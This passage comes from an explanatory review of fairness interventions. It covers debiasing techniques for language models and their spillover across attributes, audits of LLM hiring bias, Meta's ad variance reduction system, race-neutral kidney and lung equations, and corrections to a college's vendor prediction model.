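- Coherence score (LMS), the share in which at least one of the two relevant continuations is more probable than the irrelevant one. The ideal is 100%.

The combined score, called ICAT, runs from 0 to 100, and higher is better:

ICAT = LMS × min(SS, 100 − SS) / 50

A model with a coherence score of 90 and a stereotype score of 60 gets a combined score of 90 × 40/50 = 72. If an intervention makes the model less stereotyped, lowering its stereotype score to 55, but also makes it worse at language, lowering its coherence score to 75, the combined score falls to 67.5.

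A model can have a perfect stereotype score of 50 and still treat groups unevenly. Suppose half the examples about race concern black people and half concern Asian people. A model that prefers the stereotype in 70% of the examples about black people and 30% of those about Asian people scores 50.

These tests compare results across attributes such as race and religion, or sometimes across demographic groups. They contain no applicants, so researchers can't use them to determine whether two interventions help the same people. Researchers could measure the overlap between the test examples that each intervention changes, but the studies described here don't report it.

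### Ten models and four techniques

Chand and colleagues applied four techniques to ten models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. They aimed each technique at gender, race, religion and profession in turn, for a total of 160 interventions. They then scored every intervention on all four attributes, which gave 160 results for the targeted attribute and 480 for the other three.

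Two of the techniques work on the long lists of numbers, or vectors, that represent the text inside the model. To find a direction for gender, Chand and colleagues fed in pairs of phrases such as "He is" and "She is", subtracted one vector from the other, and extracted the main direction that the differences had in common. Logit steering removes from each vector h the part that lies along this direction v, which has length 1:

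h′ = h − (h · v) v

It does so in the model's second-to-last layer. Activation patching makes the same change in the last five layers.

BiasEdit alters the model's weights. Small helper networks calculate changes to one layer that make the stereotype and the anti-stereotype equally probable, while a second objective preserves the model's other predictions. Prompt debiasing leaves the weights unchanged and adds an instruction to avoid the targeted bias, with examples of neutral statements.

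| Technique | Runs in which the target's stereotype score fell, of 40 |
|---|---|
| BiasEdit | 29 (72.5%) |
| Prompt debiasing | 18 (45%) |
| Activation patching | 17 (42.5%) |
| Logit steering | 14 (35%) |

This definition of success is generous because it counts any fall in the score, including one that takes it further below 50, where the model prefers anti-stereotypes. A technique that changed scores at random would succeed about half the time, and only BiasEdit clearly did better. BiasEdit had an advantage because its helper networks were trained on StereoSet examples.

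By the combined score, 20.6% of interventions (33 of 160) significantly improved the attribute they targeted. On the other attributes, 31.5% of results (about 151 of 480) were significantly worse. These rates aren't directly comparable because the first counts improvements and the second counts harm. Chand and colleagues don't report how often the target got significantly worse or the other attributes significantly improved.

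They explain the harm by saying that a model's representations of gender, race, religion and profession are entangled, so changing one disturbs the others. Judging by their averages, part of the harm may simply be general damage to the model. The combined score for profession fell by 3.16 points when a technique targeted profession and by 3.20 when it targeted race. If the main problem were bias moving from race to profession, targeting profession should have done less damage. Coherence fell in seven of the ten models, and smaller models tended to lose more. A good control would be to remove a random direction of the same size and see how far the scores fell.

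In *Knowing Bias, Doing Better*, Pan, Raj and colleagues (2026) also found that BiasEdit could damage a model. When they used it to target gender bias in a model with 3 billion parameters, accuracy on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, fell from 51.0% to 28.6%.

The religion results are particularly uncertain because they rest on only 78 examples. If the model's preference changes in one of them, the stereotype score moves by 1.3 points and the combined score by up to 2.6, almost as much as the average losses for profession. Race has 976 examples, so one change moves the combined score by at most 0.2 points. Religion showed both the largest helpful and the largest harmful spillovers, as one would expect from a small sample.

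Critics have found other flaws in StereoSet, including spelling and grammar problems, and have questioned whether some of its "stereotypes" reflect harmful bias. It is also based on the stereotypes of English-speaking societies. The study is good evidence that these techniques can do harm outside their target, but its percentages may not apply to larger models or other tests.

### Training a model on gender alone

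*Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das, 2026) used a different test, BBQ, which consists of multiple-choice questions. One describes parents choosing between a male and a female preschool teacher, then asks who is a good teacher. In the ambiguous version, the text doesn't provide the answer, so the correct choice is "Not answerable". In the clear version, the man has more experience and the woman has bad reviews.

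Paraschou and colleagues trained three models on gender questions only, using direct preference optimisation, which makes the correct answer more probable relative to a wrong one. They then tested the models on nine attributes. Overall accuracy rose for every attribute in every model, but for physical appearance the gain came entirely from the clear questions.

| Accuracy on physical appearance | Ambiguous, before | Ambiguous, after | Clear, before | Clear, after |
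|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 88.8% | 77.8% | 47.3% | 72.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.6% | 43.3% | 68.0% | 88.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 88.1% | 85.7% | 66.9% | 75.6% |

Training may have made the models more likely to choose a person, which would raise accuracy when the text contains the answer but lower it when the text doesn't. Llama also became less accurate on ambiguous questions about sexual orientation (by 5.6 points) and disability (by 4.0). All three models improved on ambiguous questions about race, so the effect differed by attribute.

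A fall in accuracy here doesn't necessarily mean more stereotyping, because a wrong answer can go against the stereotype. The significance tests treat each trained model as fixed, so they show that the change is unlikely to be due to the choice of test questions, but a second training run could have given a different result.

### Evidence that one attribute can help another

Lan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models*, report mostly helpful spillover from a method called HEIMAT. It first prompts the model to complete sentences about people and collects the demographic words that come up. It then builds sets of prompts that differ only in such a word, and trains the model to predict the same continuations for all of them. The quantity that training reduces is

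loss = (1/n) × Σ KL(pᵢ ‖ p̄)

where pᵢ is the model's prediction for prompt i, p̄ is the average prediction over the n prompts, and KL measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The loss is zero when all the predictions are the same, whatever they are. If the model gives "doctor" a probability of 40% after "man" and 10% after "woman", it can reach zero by settling on 10%, 25% or 40% for both. This is the same gap in the definition that lets a college reach demographic parity by levelling down.

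Lan and colleagues trained five small models, three English and two French, on gender and race only. They tested them with CrowS-Pairs, which compares a more stereotyped sentence with a less stereotyped one and again has an ideal score of 50. Across the seven untargeted categories and five models, 26 of the 35 scores moved closer to 50 and nine moved away. The average distance from 50 fell from 12.0 points to 9.7.

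HEIMAT worked best on gender and race, the attributes it targeted, and had a weaker effect on the others. The average distance from 50 for gender and race fell from 6.3 points to 3.0, although only seven of their ten results moved closer to 50.

The spillover also increased some biases. In the French model CamemBERT, the disability score rose from 62.1 to 77.3, and in TinyBERT the sexual orientation score rose from 47.6 to 65.5. CamemBERT's nationality score counts as an improvement, but it moved from 62.5 to 37.9, so a preference for stereotypes became an almost equally strong preference against them.

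A model's score can also approach 50 because the model has become worse at language, since random choices would score 50. HEIMAT barely changed the models' average results on standard language tasks, which makes this explanation less likely. But most of the models were trained further on each of those tasks before being tested, which could have repaired some damage.

Pan and colleagues provide more direct evidence that attributes share something inside a model. Their method, KnowBias, strengthens neurons instead of suppressing them. A neuron is a single unit in the network, and its activation is the number it passes on. They asked the model yes-or-no questions, such as whether race influences problem-solving skills, and found the neurons that contributed most to the right answers. In Llama 3.2 3B, they selected 384 neurons (0.17% of the total) and doubled their activations whenever the model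 was in use.

They also used questions about one attribute to identify neurons, then tested how strengthening those neurons affected results for the other attributes. The next table gives combined StereoSet scores for Llama 3.2 3B and includes a control in which they strengthened randomly chosen neurons.

| Neurons strengthened | Gender | Race | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.0 | 74.9 | 62.0 |
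| Random | 71.1 | 76.0 | 67.6 |
| From gender questions | 84.0 | 78.4 | 68.8 |
| From race questions | 85.5 | 82.3 | 67.8 |
| From religion questions | 83.5 | 78.3 | 68.4 |
| From all three, combined | 85.9 | 80.8 | 72.0 |

Neurons from race or religion questions improved the gender score about as much as neurons from gender questions did. The race score improved less. Neurons from any single attribute improved the religion score hardly more than random neurons did, so its rise from 62.0 to 68.8 with gender neurons is not clear evidence that those neurons reduce religious bias.

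Pan and colleagues then compared the combined set with separate sets for each attribute on five measures of bias. The combined set did better on 11 of the 15 results, including all five for gender and four of the five for religion. For race, the separate set did better on three of the five. Some margins were tiny, and the comparison covers only one small model. The results also don't show that every attribute depends on the same neurons. When Pan and colleagues strengthened only the neurons that all three attributes shared, the religion score was 64.2, lower than with random neurons.

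Across three models, KnowBias improved 41 of 45 bias scores relative to no intervention. This result probably overstates the method's benefit a little, because Pan and colleagues used StereoSet to choose settings such as how much to strengthen the neurons. But KnowBias and BiasEdit had such different effects on the same model that whether reducing bias harms other attributes must depend at least partly on the technique.

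### The same technique, opposite effects

In some cases a technique that reduces bias on two attributes increases it on a third. Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, asked the model Gemma 2 9B to match 41 occupations with a race, a gender or a level of education. They measured bias as the distance between the model's answers and a reference:

bias = Σ P(c) × ln [ P(c) / R(c) ]

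P(c) is the share of answers in category c, and R(c) is the reference share. For race and gender, R(c) is the same for every category. For education, it comes from official US figures on the qualifications of people in each occupation.

Shan and Mueller used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into features that are easier to interpret. They switched off 100 features per layer. With the attribution method, they chose the features that most influenced the model's answer, and with the correlation method, they chose those whose activity most closely followed the demographic label. The table shows how bias changed when they chose the features using the education task.

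| How they chose the features | Education bias | Gender bias | Race bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | +75.5% | −9.7% | −9.4% |
| Correlation | −30.7% | about −4% | about +3% |

Attribution increased education bias because the model began to answer "Bachelor's degree" for almost everything. For teachers, its answers had covered several levels of education, but switching off the features left only one. Correlation, by contrast, brought the answers closer to the official figures.

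The 75.5% means that the model became less accurate about the education of people in various jobs. It doesn't show that the model treated less educated people worse. It is also a percentage of the original bias, so the same absolute change would look larger if that bias had been smaller.

The effects also varied within a single attribute. When Shan and Mueller chose race features by attribution on the names task, race bias in occupations fell by an average of 34.2%, while accuracy at matching names with races fell by only 2.1%. Bias fell for engineers, developers and cashiers but rose for janitors, carpenters and counsellors.

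Two other studies found that some groups benefited less than others. *Decoding-Time Debiasing via Process Reward Models* (2026) tested methods that check and correct text as the model writes it. On average across four models, the methods worked best on gender and nationality and worst on class and disability, where bias tends to be harder to detect.

*Beyond Model Weights* (2026) tested interventions on diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage in steps instead of writing it word by word. Of the 11 categories, bias was greatest for age, physical appearance, socioeconomic status and disability. Most interventions reduced bias across the categories but left their order from most to least biased largely unchanged. The exceptions were two versions that brought bias scores close to zero in every category.

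### Hate speech and swapped group names

A wrong decision in hate speech detection can remove an innocent comment or leave an abusive one online. Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, compared interventions on comments that mention a race, gender or religion. No intervention consistently reduced bias on every measure for all three attributes.

Counterfactual data augmentation adds copies of the training comments with the group changed, for example from "black" to "white". Wang and colleagues used it to train BERT, then swapped the groups in test comments and measured how much the model's predictions changed. For race, the average change fell from 3.2 points to 0.5.

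But the racial gap in false negatives, the hateful comments that the model missed, grew from 10.0 points to 18.5, while the gaps for gender and religion shrank. Real comments about black and white people differ in more than the group's name, so a model can ignore the name and still miss more abuse against one group.

### Hiring decisions by race and sex

Hiring tests show more directly which groups a model favours. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, asked 14 models whether to call back applicants for jobs taken from real advertisements. They compared 24,024 pairs of invented applicants who were identical except that one had a name typical of black Americans and the other a name typical of white Americans. They also ran a similar test for sex bias on 13 of the models.

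The only model from 2023, GPT-3.5 Turbo, favoured white and male names. None of the newer models significantly favoured white names. Nine significantly favoured black names and four showed no significant difference, though two of the nine results are no longer significant after correcting for the number of models tested. Ten of the 12 newer models tested for sex bias favoured women. A positive number in the table means the model called white or male applicants more often.

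| Model | White minus black, points | Men minus women, points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | not significant | −5.80 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | −0.14 (not significant) | +0.11 (not significant) |

A measure that ignored the direction of bias would rank DeepSeek-V3.1 as slightly more biased by sex than GPT-3.5 Turbo and hide that the two models favour opposite sexes. Equal treatment by race also doesn't guarantee equal treatment by sex. In the table, Claude 3 Haiku had no significant racial gap but favoured women more strongly than any other model did.

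The net gaps also don't show how often the name changed a model's answer. Llama 3.1 8B favoured black names by 3.01 points, but it gave the two applicants different answers in 3,643 pairs (15%). The net gap implies that about 2,180 of those pairs favoured the black applicant and 1,460 the white one. Gemma 4 31B gave different answers in only 547 pairs. Race can't explain every difference, because two names can affect a model differently for other reasons.

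Gao and colleagues think changes in how companies train models after the initial stage caused the reversal. Their audit can't confirm this, because models from different years differ in many other ways and the audit didn't test any intervention. The newest models in the audit date from April 2026, and several are smaller versions, so the companies' most capable models could behave differently.

The direction of the bias may also depend on what the model has to decide. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés, covering two sexes and six racial or ethnic groups. They asked five models, most of them older or small, to estimate a salary. All five gave the male versions a higher average salary, by 1.0% to 2.8%, and did so within every racial or ethnic group. One of the five was a DeepSeek model, whereas DeepSeek-V3.1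 had favoured women in the callback test.

Besides having different names, honorifics and pronouns, the men's versions of the résumés used words such as "decisive" and the women's used words such as "empathetic". Keita and colleagues tested the name and pronouns separately from the wording on 300 résumés. Where the name and pronouns had a detectable effect, they accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the gap, and the wording accounted for the rest.

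### Asking the model to be fair

Keita and colleagues also varied the role they gave the model. One prompt described a recruiter working under time pressure with no training in avoiding bias, and another described a senior expert who uses standard methods and has had fairness training. The gap between men and women remained in both roles, and the senior role widened it in some models and narrowed it in others. The two roles also differ in experience, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of mentioning fairness.

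Other prompts have improved scores for one attribute and lowered them for another. Pan and colleagues tested self-debiasing, which prompts the model to reconsider its answer and avoid stereotypes. With Qwen 3 4B, the combined StereoSet score for gender rose from 73.5 to 77.6, but the score for race fell from 74.4 to 58.3 and the score for religion from 74.5 to 60.7. On StereoSet's other format, which tests stereotypes within a single sentence, all three scores rose. A developer who used only one format could therefore see either an improvement or a decline for race, depending on the format.

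Wang and colleagues got a similar result when they added a fairness instruction to a hate speech prompt for Qwen3-4B. Their measure of the gap between religions in false positives (harmless comments that the model flagged) fell from 21.1 points to 4.7, but their measure of the gap in accuracy rose from 17.4 to 19.3.

Keita and colleagues cite a 2025 hiring study by Karvonen and Marks in which simple anti-bias instructions stopped working once the prompt included realistic details. The gaps in interview rates reached 12 percentage points and favoured black and female candidates. An employer who assumed that the model disfavoured those candidates, and told it to give them more help, could widen such a gap.

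## What happened to each group when systems in use were changed

The experiments described so far did not affect anyone's loan, job or place on a transplant list. Evidence from systems in use is scarcer and harder to compare. The table lists three changes to such systems in the United States, along with a simulation using a Canadian college's records.

| Change | Evidence on each group | Can it trace individuals? | What else changed |
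|---|---|---|---|
| Meta evens out the audiences of housing adverts | Live tests and compliance reports | No | Meta also dropped a targeting tool and some targeting options |
| Transplant centres stop using race to estimate kidney function | Counts of patients and transplant rates | Partly, through medical records | Two new rules took effect within six months of each other |
| Clinics stop using race to interpret lung tests | Projections from health surveys and patient records | Yes, within the projections | Only some clinics' equipment has changed |
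| A college corrects its predictions of who will finish | Simulation on past student records | Yes, within the simulation | Nothing, because the simulation changes only the predictions |

### Housing adverts on Meta

In June 2022 Meta, which owns Facebook, settled a US government complaint about housing adverts. Advertisers choose an audience, but Meta's algorithms decide who within it sees the advert, and the government alleged that these algorithms discriminated by race, sex and other traits. According to the Justice Department's page on the case, Meta agreed to build a Variance Reduction System to correct this. It also stopped using its Special Ad Audience tool for housing adverts and withdrew targeting options that described protected groups. Austin (2023), a Meta vice president, reports in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* that the new system started with American housing adverts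 in January 2023 and covered employment and credit adverts by that October.

For each advert, the system compares two shares for every group. The eligible share is the group's share of all the adverts that Meta recently showed to the advertiser's chosen audience. The delivered share is its share of the times Meta has shown this particular advert. The difference between them is the variance:

variance = ½ × Σ |eligible share − delivered share|

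If men and women each have an eligible share of 50% but men have received 40% of the showings, the variance is 10%. Meta would have to move 10% of the showings from women to men to remove it.

Adverts compete in an auction for space on a user's screen, and the system adjusts the housing advert's bid. *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Meta's technical paper, describes one controller for sex and another for estimated race. Each controller receives the direction of the advert's current imbalance and a summary of the user's activity that excludes the user's sex and race. The bid rises only if both controllers select an increase.

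Under this rule, if an advert has reached too few women and too few black people, the system raises the bid only for black women, assuming the controllers judge every user correctly. White women and black men get no help, although each belongs to one of those groups. The stronger version of the system lowers the bid for them.

Meta tried both versions in a simulator that replayed logged auctions, then in a two-week randomised test on its live platform. The table shows the fall in the share of adverts with a variance above 10%.

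| | Sex | Estimated race |
|---|---|---|
| Raising bids only, simulation | 84% | 51% |
| Raising bids only, live test | 54% | 30% |
| Raising and lowering bids, simulation | 92% | 68% |
| Raising and lowering bids, live test | 76% | 54% |

The simulator overstated the benefit every time. The live test also suggests that lowering bids effectively reduces variance. This is concerning because a lower bid takes an advert away from one group without necessarily showing it to the other.

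The settlement set targets for the share of adverts that must have a low variance, and the consulting firm Guidehouse checks whether they are met. Its *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) covers housing adverts with at least 300 showings between May and August 2024. The variance was 10% or less for 93.7% of these adverts by sex, against a target of 90.2%, and for 83.8% by estimated race, against a target of 80.1%. With a stricter limit of 5%, the shares were 86.3% for sex and 64.0% for estimated race, also above target.

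These figures don't show which groups gained. The variance doesn't include the sign of each difference, so an advert that reached too many white people counts the same as one that reached too few. Guidehouse also had only totals for each advert, so it couldn't trace individual users. The racial totals are estimates, because Meta infers race from surnames and local census data and assigns a race when the estimated probability is at least 50%. When Guidehouse raised this threshold to 60% in an artificial dataset, the share of adverts within the 10% limit rose from 78.6% to 80.5%. This rise of 1.9 points is about half the margin by which Meta met its target for race, although random noise that Meta adds for privacy may explain part of the change.

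*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* describes other gaps in the targets. They count showings instead of people, so an advert that 100 men see once each and one woman sees 100 times has no variance by sex. They also count every advert equally, whatever its size. The targets allow Meta to leave 19% of the larger adverts above the 10% limit for race. In a sample of about 33,000 political adverts, the biggest 19% accounted for 79% of all showings. The targets would therefore allow Meta to exempt its biggest adverts, though nothing suggests that it does.

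### Fewer people reached at a higher cost

The same researchers tested the system from outside by buying adverts. They ran each advert twice, once with a housing label, which switches the system on, and once without. The adverts were for hair products, golf, university courses, insurance and financial services rather than housing, because Meta may reject a housing advert that lacks the label. Each copy ran for a day on a $20 budget and went to a list of North Carolina voters with equal numbers of black men, black women, white men and white women. Six adverts, two attributes and three repeats gave 36 pairs.

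Without the system, the variance by race exceeded 10% in all 18 comparisons. With it, the variance was below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. Variance by sex was already below 5% in 15 of 18 comparisons without the system. The researchers couldn't see Meta's figures for each group's share of the eligible audience, so they estimated them from the average audience of the adverts that ran with the system on. Those adverts may therefore look closer to the target than they were. But the audiences did change. The black share of the hair-product advert's audience fell from between 60% and 65% to about 44%.

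On average, switching the system on reduced the number of people reached by 9.8% and raised the cost of reaching 1,000 people by 12.0%. Without the system, Meta showed the hair-product advert mostly to black users and women, and with it, fewer of both saw the advert. In four of the six comparisons, fewer people in the other group saw it too, which is levelling down. In a fifth, one group lost many viewers and the other didn't gain as many.

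A system built to protect black users can reduce how many of them see an advert, because it tries to match the audience to the mix of eligible users, whichever group is over-represented. For real housing adverts, the effect could be the opposite. The paired adverts also ran on separate lists of voters, where competition from other advertisers may have differed. The detailed group results come from a single advert. The overall loss of reach is better supported than any one group's loss.

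That loss was avoidable. The researchers also tried splitting an advert's budget, which reached more people in every group than Meta's system did and cost advertisers less.

Meta voluntarily extended the system to employment and credit adverts, where it seems to have had less effect. When the researchers labelled the hair-product advert as either type, between 55% and 60% of its audience was black, much closer to the result without the system. Employers and regulators therefore can't assume that the compliance figures for housing hold for jobs.

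### Race and the kidney waiting list

Doctors use the level of creatinine, a waste product, to estimate how well the kidneys filter blood. A lower estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR) means worse kidney function, and American patients can start to build up waiting time for a transplant once their eGFR falls to about 20. According to ConsultantLive's *OPTN Policy Gave Back Time to Waitlisted Black Kidney Candidates*, older equations gave black patients values about 16% to 18% higher than other patients with the same results. A black patient who would otherwise have scored 18 would have scored about 21, and could not start building up waiting time until their kidneys got worse.

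The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which runs the national waiting list, changed this in two stages. In mid-2022 it required centres to use race-neutral estimates for new registrations. According to *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease*, this change didn't help black patients who were already on the list. From January 2023, a second policy required centres to search those patients' records and restore the waiting time they had missed.

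By July 2023, more than 6,100 black kidney candidates had received credit for a median of 1.7 extra years of waiting time, according to UNOS's *New monitoring data shows kidney policies aimed at reducing health disparities* (2023). By June 2025, 21,119 had received credit for a total of 51,061 years, an average of 2.4 each, according to a study by Khazanchi and colleagues summarised in HealthDay's *Wait Time Modification Policy Tied to Increase in Kidney Transplants*. They analysed 181,314 candidates, 31.1% of them black, and linked the second policy to 5.3 additional transplants per 1,000 listings among black candidates.

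It is less clear whether other patients lost out. *OPTN Lookback to Fix Race Based Kidney Test Boosted Black Transplants*, from the news aggregator Particle News, reports that transplant rates for other candidates did not change significantly. But a loss could be too small to detect. If the number of kidneys stayed the same and black candidates had 31.1% of listings, 5.3 more transplants per 1,000 for them would mean only about 2.4 fewer per 1,000 for everyone else. OPTN (2024) lists measures for monitoring the race-neutral calculation, such as waiting time and deaths on the list, but they all concern black candidates, so they wouldn't reveal such a loss.

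The study was not a randomised experiment. Comparing black candidates with others removes the effect of anything that changed for everyone, such as the supply of kidneys, but not of other changes that mainly helped black patients, such as the 2022 rule on new registrations.

Among black patients, the gains depended on old records. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* describes one transplant centre that traced all 274 of its black patients who were eligible for extra waiting time.

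| Outcome for eligible black patients | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Received extra waiting time | 109 | 40% |
| Lacked the laboratory records | 104 | 38% |
| Already had a transplant | 26 | 9% |
| Removed from the list | 26 | 9% |
| Had died | 9 | 3% |

The 109 patients who gained time received between one month and 21 years, with a median of 1.7 years. Patients who gained nothing were more likely to have only recent blood tests, taken after they had started dialysis. Patients who saw a specialist early would have had tests on file from the years when the old equation disadvantaged them, unlike those who first saw one after their kidneys had failed. The correction therefore probably missed many of the black patients with the worst access to care.

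Particle News reports that under a third of eligible black candidates nationally received extra time. That doesn't fit easily with the other published figures, since 21,119 people would be 37% of the black candidates in the study. The two figures must count different people, but by either one, most black candidates received no extra time.

### Lung tests, where a gain can also be a loss

Doctors judge a lung test by comparing the patient's result with the normal value for someone similar. Equations from 2012 set lower normal values for black and Asian people. Race-neutral equations from 2022 replace the separate standards with a weighted average, so the same result now looks worse than before for a black patient and better than before for a white patient.

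The Institute for Public Accuracy's *Assessing Race-Neutral Tests for Lung Function* notes that some testing equipment still uses the old values. The main evidence is therefore a projection of what would happen if everyone switched. The change could alter findings of lung impairment for 12.5 million of 249 million Americans. The table shows projected net changes for the two largest groups.

| | Black Americans | White Americans |
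|---|---|---|
| People with non-obstructive impairment, such as reduced lung capacity | 2.34 million more | 5.37 million fewer |
| People whose lungs disqualify them from firefighting | 754,000 more | 1.27 million fewer |
| Yearly disability pay for veterans | $1.10 billion more | $0.52 billion less |

The same reclassification can help or harm a person, depending on how an organisation uses it. A black veteran with a worse result might receive more disability pay but fail the medical for the fire service. A worse result could also lead to earlier treatment, or make a surgeon less willing to operate. A single count of black people who "benefited" would therefore mean little.

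The firefighting figures also show that the net change can be much smaller than the number of people affected. Across all groups, 1.45 million people become eligible and 826,000 become ineligible. The number disqualified therefore falls by 624,000, but the change affects 2.28 million people. Most of them will never apply to be firefighters, so these are counts of possible effects.

The two equations are an example of predictive multiplicity on a national scale. They predicted symptoms, hospital visits and deaths about equally well, but they give different results on the same test for millions of people.

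The researchers also applied both equations to 1,399 people who were waiting for a lung transplant in January 2020. Switching would have moved 1,243 of them up or down the list. Black and Asian patients would have moved up 21 places on average, shortening their expected wait by 4.3 days, while Hispanic and white patients would have dropped four places and waited 1.1 days longer. One patient would have gained 150 places and another lost 80. The transplant system stopped using this lung measure for priority in 2021, so these moves are only simulated.

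### Correcting a model the college can't open

Many organisations buy their models and can't retrain them. McConvey and colleagues studied one such case at the Ontario college, where a vendor's software flags students who may not finish their programme and advisers then contact them. The vendor's contract rules out changing the model or how it learns, so the college can work only with the scores, its own records and the cutoffs.

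McConvey and colleagues couldn't run their corrections on the vendor's model, so they built a replica of the same general type, trained it on the college's past records and then treated it as a black box. They can't say how closely its predictions match those of the vendor's model. Six corrections were usable. Five needed only scores, group labels and in some cases past outcomes, while the sixth also used student records to train a stand-in model. They dropped a seventh because it could handle only two groups at a time and would have taken months to compute even for two.

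In the earlier examples, people wanted a favourable prediction. Here, students who are predicted to finish get no call from an adviser. The table therefore shows the share of students who didn't finish but were predicted to, out of all those who didn't finish. The researchers applied each correction separately for age, gender and residency.

| | Under 25 | 25 to 35 | Over 35 | Women | Men | Domestic | International |
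|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 43% | 62% | 67% | 56% | 41% | 44% | 56% |
| One new cutoff for everyone | 49% | 67% | 71% | 61% | 45% | 50% | 56% |
| Scores recalibrated by group | 43% | 62% | 68% | 56% | 41% | 44% | 56% |
| Reject option | 36% | 56% | 63% | 50% | 34% | 38% | 58% |
| Flipping by bias score | 43% | 62% | 67% | 84% | 73% | 44% | 55% |
| Stand-in model | 43% | 62% | 67% | 56% | 41% | 44% | 77% |
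| Half of each group expected to finish | 12% | 13% | 16% | 12% | 12% | 16% | 9% |

The bias-score method almost closed the gap it targeted between men's and women's true positive rates, but it did so by predicting success for nearly everyone, so the system would miss 84% of the women and 73% of the men who needed help. The stand-in model changed 706 predictions for residency, all for international students. Like the reject option, it wrongly treated the smaller group as the disadvantaged one, and so it hid more struggling international students from advisers.

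For gender, the reject option treated the smallest category as disadvantaged. This was the 42 test students of unknown gender, a label that covers non-binary students as well as missing data. The method changed 1,688 predictions. The published rates imply that only four of these were for students in that category, and that three of those four students did not finish. The other 1,684 changes moved men and women onto the advisers' list.

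The method in the last row would flag about half of all students, although its results look best. With 3,000 new students and 15 advisers, each adviser would have about 100 students to contact in the first weeks of term. McConvey and colleagues count this against the method, but the overload comes from their choice of a 50% target. The uncorrected model predicted that about 82% of students would finish. Setting cutoffs so that each group had that same predicted rate would also achieve demographic parity, and the list of flagged students would be no longer than before. It would include more international students and fewer domestic ones.

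Whether that would be an improvement depends on why international students finish more often, which the records don't show. The study also can't show whether a call from an adviser helps, because no student received different support as a result of the study, and the recorded outcomes may already reflect support the college gave at the time.

### Why before-and-after figures can't show overlap

Identifying the people for whom an intervention changed the decision requires both the old and the new system's decisions about each person. But before-and-after figures usually give the old system's decisions about one set of people and the new system's decisions about another.

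Suppose a lender approved 40% of women last year and approves 50% this year with a new model. Even if this year's applicants are exactly like last year's, the new model may have changed anywhere from 10% to 90% of the decisions about women. The change is 10% if the new model approves every woman the old one would have approved, plus another 10% of the women who applied. It is 90% if the new model refuses every woman the old one would have approved and approves only women the old one would have refused. If another lender with similar applicants also goes from 40% to 50% using a different method, the overlap between the women the two methods help could be anything from zero to 100%.

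Randomised tests don't solve this problem. Meta's live test measured the average effect of each version well because Meta assigned adverts to versions at random. But each advert ran under only one version, so the test can't show which users would have seen it under both.

Running both methods on the same records can show how much their changes overlap. McConvey and colleagues had every method's predictions for the same 42,138 students. They report only how many predictions each method changed, but those figures limit how large the overlap could be. For residency, the stand-in model changed 706 predictions, all for international students. The reject option changed 1,141, of which only about 90 were for international students. Even if all 90 were among the 706, the overlap would be about 5% of the predictions changed by either method.

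The kidney records would allow a similar comparison. At the single centre, 109 patients gained waiting time and 104 lacked the records to prove their case. A simpler policy could have given all 213 the median credit of 1.7 years. The typical gain would have been the same, but only 109 of the 213 patients (51%) would have gained time under both policies. National transplant rates before and after the change could not show that difference.

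Replaying old records has limits because decisions affect one another. Meta's system adjusts its bids according to who has already seen the advert, and Meta's simulator reproduced this only roughly. On the lung transplant list, 611 of the 1,243 patients who changed position would have had the same score under both equations, and moved only because other people's scores changed. Checking each person's score separately would have missed almost half of those affected, so when people compete for the same places, a comparison has to rerun the whole list under each method.

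## Choosing and combining methods

A college with a fixed number of places can't help more women by combining two interventions that help different women. Suppose two methods each fill the college's 35 places with 21 men and 14 women, and both keep the eight women whom the baseline accepted. One method adds the women ranked 9 to 14, and the other adds those ranked 9 to 11 and 15 to 17. Together they would help nine women, but the college has only six new places for women. Admitting all nine would raise the women's selection rate to 42.5%, and the college would then need about 43 places to keep parity.

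The college could toss a coin to choose between the two methods. The three women both methods add would be certain of a place, and the other six would each have a 50% chance. More women would have a chance than under either method alone, but still only six would get in.

### Chaining interventions

Researchers usually combine interventions by chaining them. For example, they might edit the training data, train a model on it with a fairness penalty, and then adjust that model's decisions. In *Cascaded Debiasing*, an early large test, Ghai, Mishra and Mueller (2022) ran nine interventions alone and in all 50 combinations with at most one intervention per stage, using logistic regression on the Adult, Compas, German and Bank datasets.

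Longer chains of interventions had better fairness scores on average. The share of measured gaps below one percentage point rose from 2% with no intervention to 12% with three. But three interventions beat two on fairness in only half of the comparisons and did worse on accuracy or F1 score in 75%. Ghai and colleagues therefore suggest stopping at two in most cases.

With three interventions, the disadvantaged group's selection rate rose from 34% to 44%, partly because the models approved more people overall. The overall selection rate rose by one percentage point with one intervention, two points with two and seven points with three. A college with 100 applicants would need seven more places if it used three interventions, so Ghai and colleagues advise caution about adding a third where the number of places is fixed.

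They also looked at 13 interventions and chains that narrowed the gap between men's and women's false negative rates (the share of qualified people the model rejects) on the Adult data. Only three lowered the rate for both sexes. Five lowered it for women and raised it for men. The other five raised it for at least one sex without lowering it for women, so they improved the fairness score by levelling down.

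Ghai and colleagues recommend chains partly because chains take most of the places in the top-ten lists for fairness, including nine of the ten on one measure. This is weak evidence, because 50 of the 60 entries in the ranking were chains, so a top ten drawn at random would include about eight.

### Twelve techniques on clinical data

FairSelect, a toolkit published in July 2026, tests interventions alone and in combination and measures gaps between intersectional subgroups. Souligne, Mixton-Garcia and Subbian (2026) report its results for twelve techniques: three pre-processing, five in-processing and four post-processing. Many are familiar, such as reweighing, massaging, EGR and the reject option.

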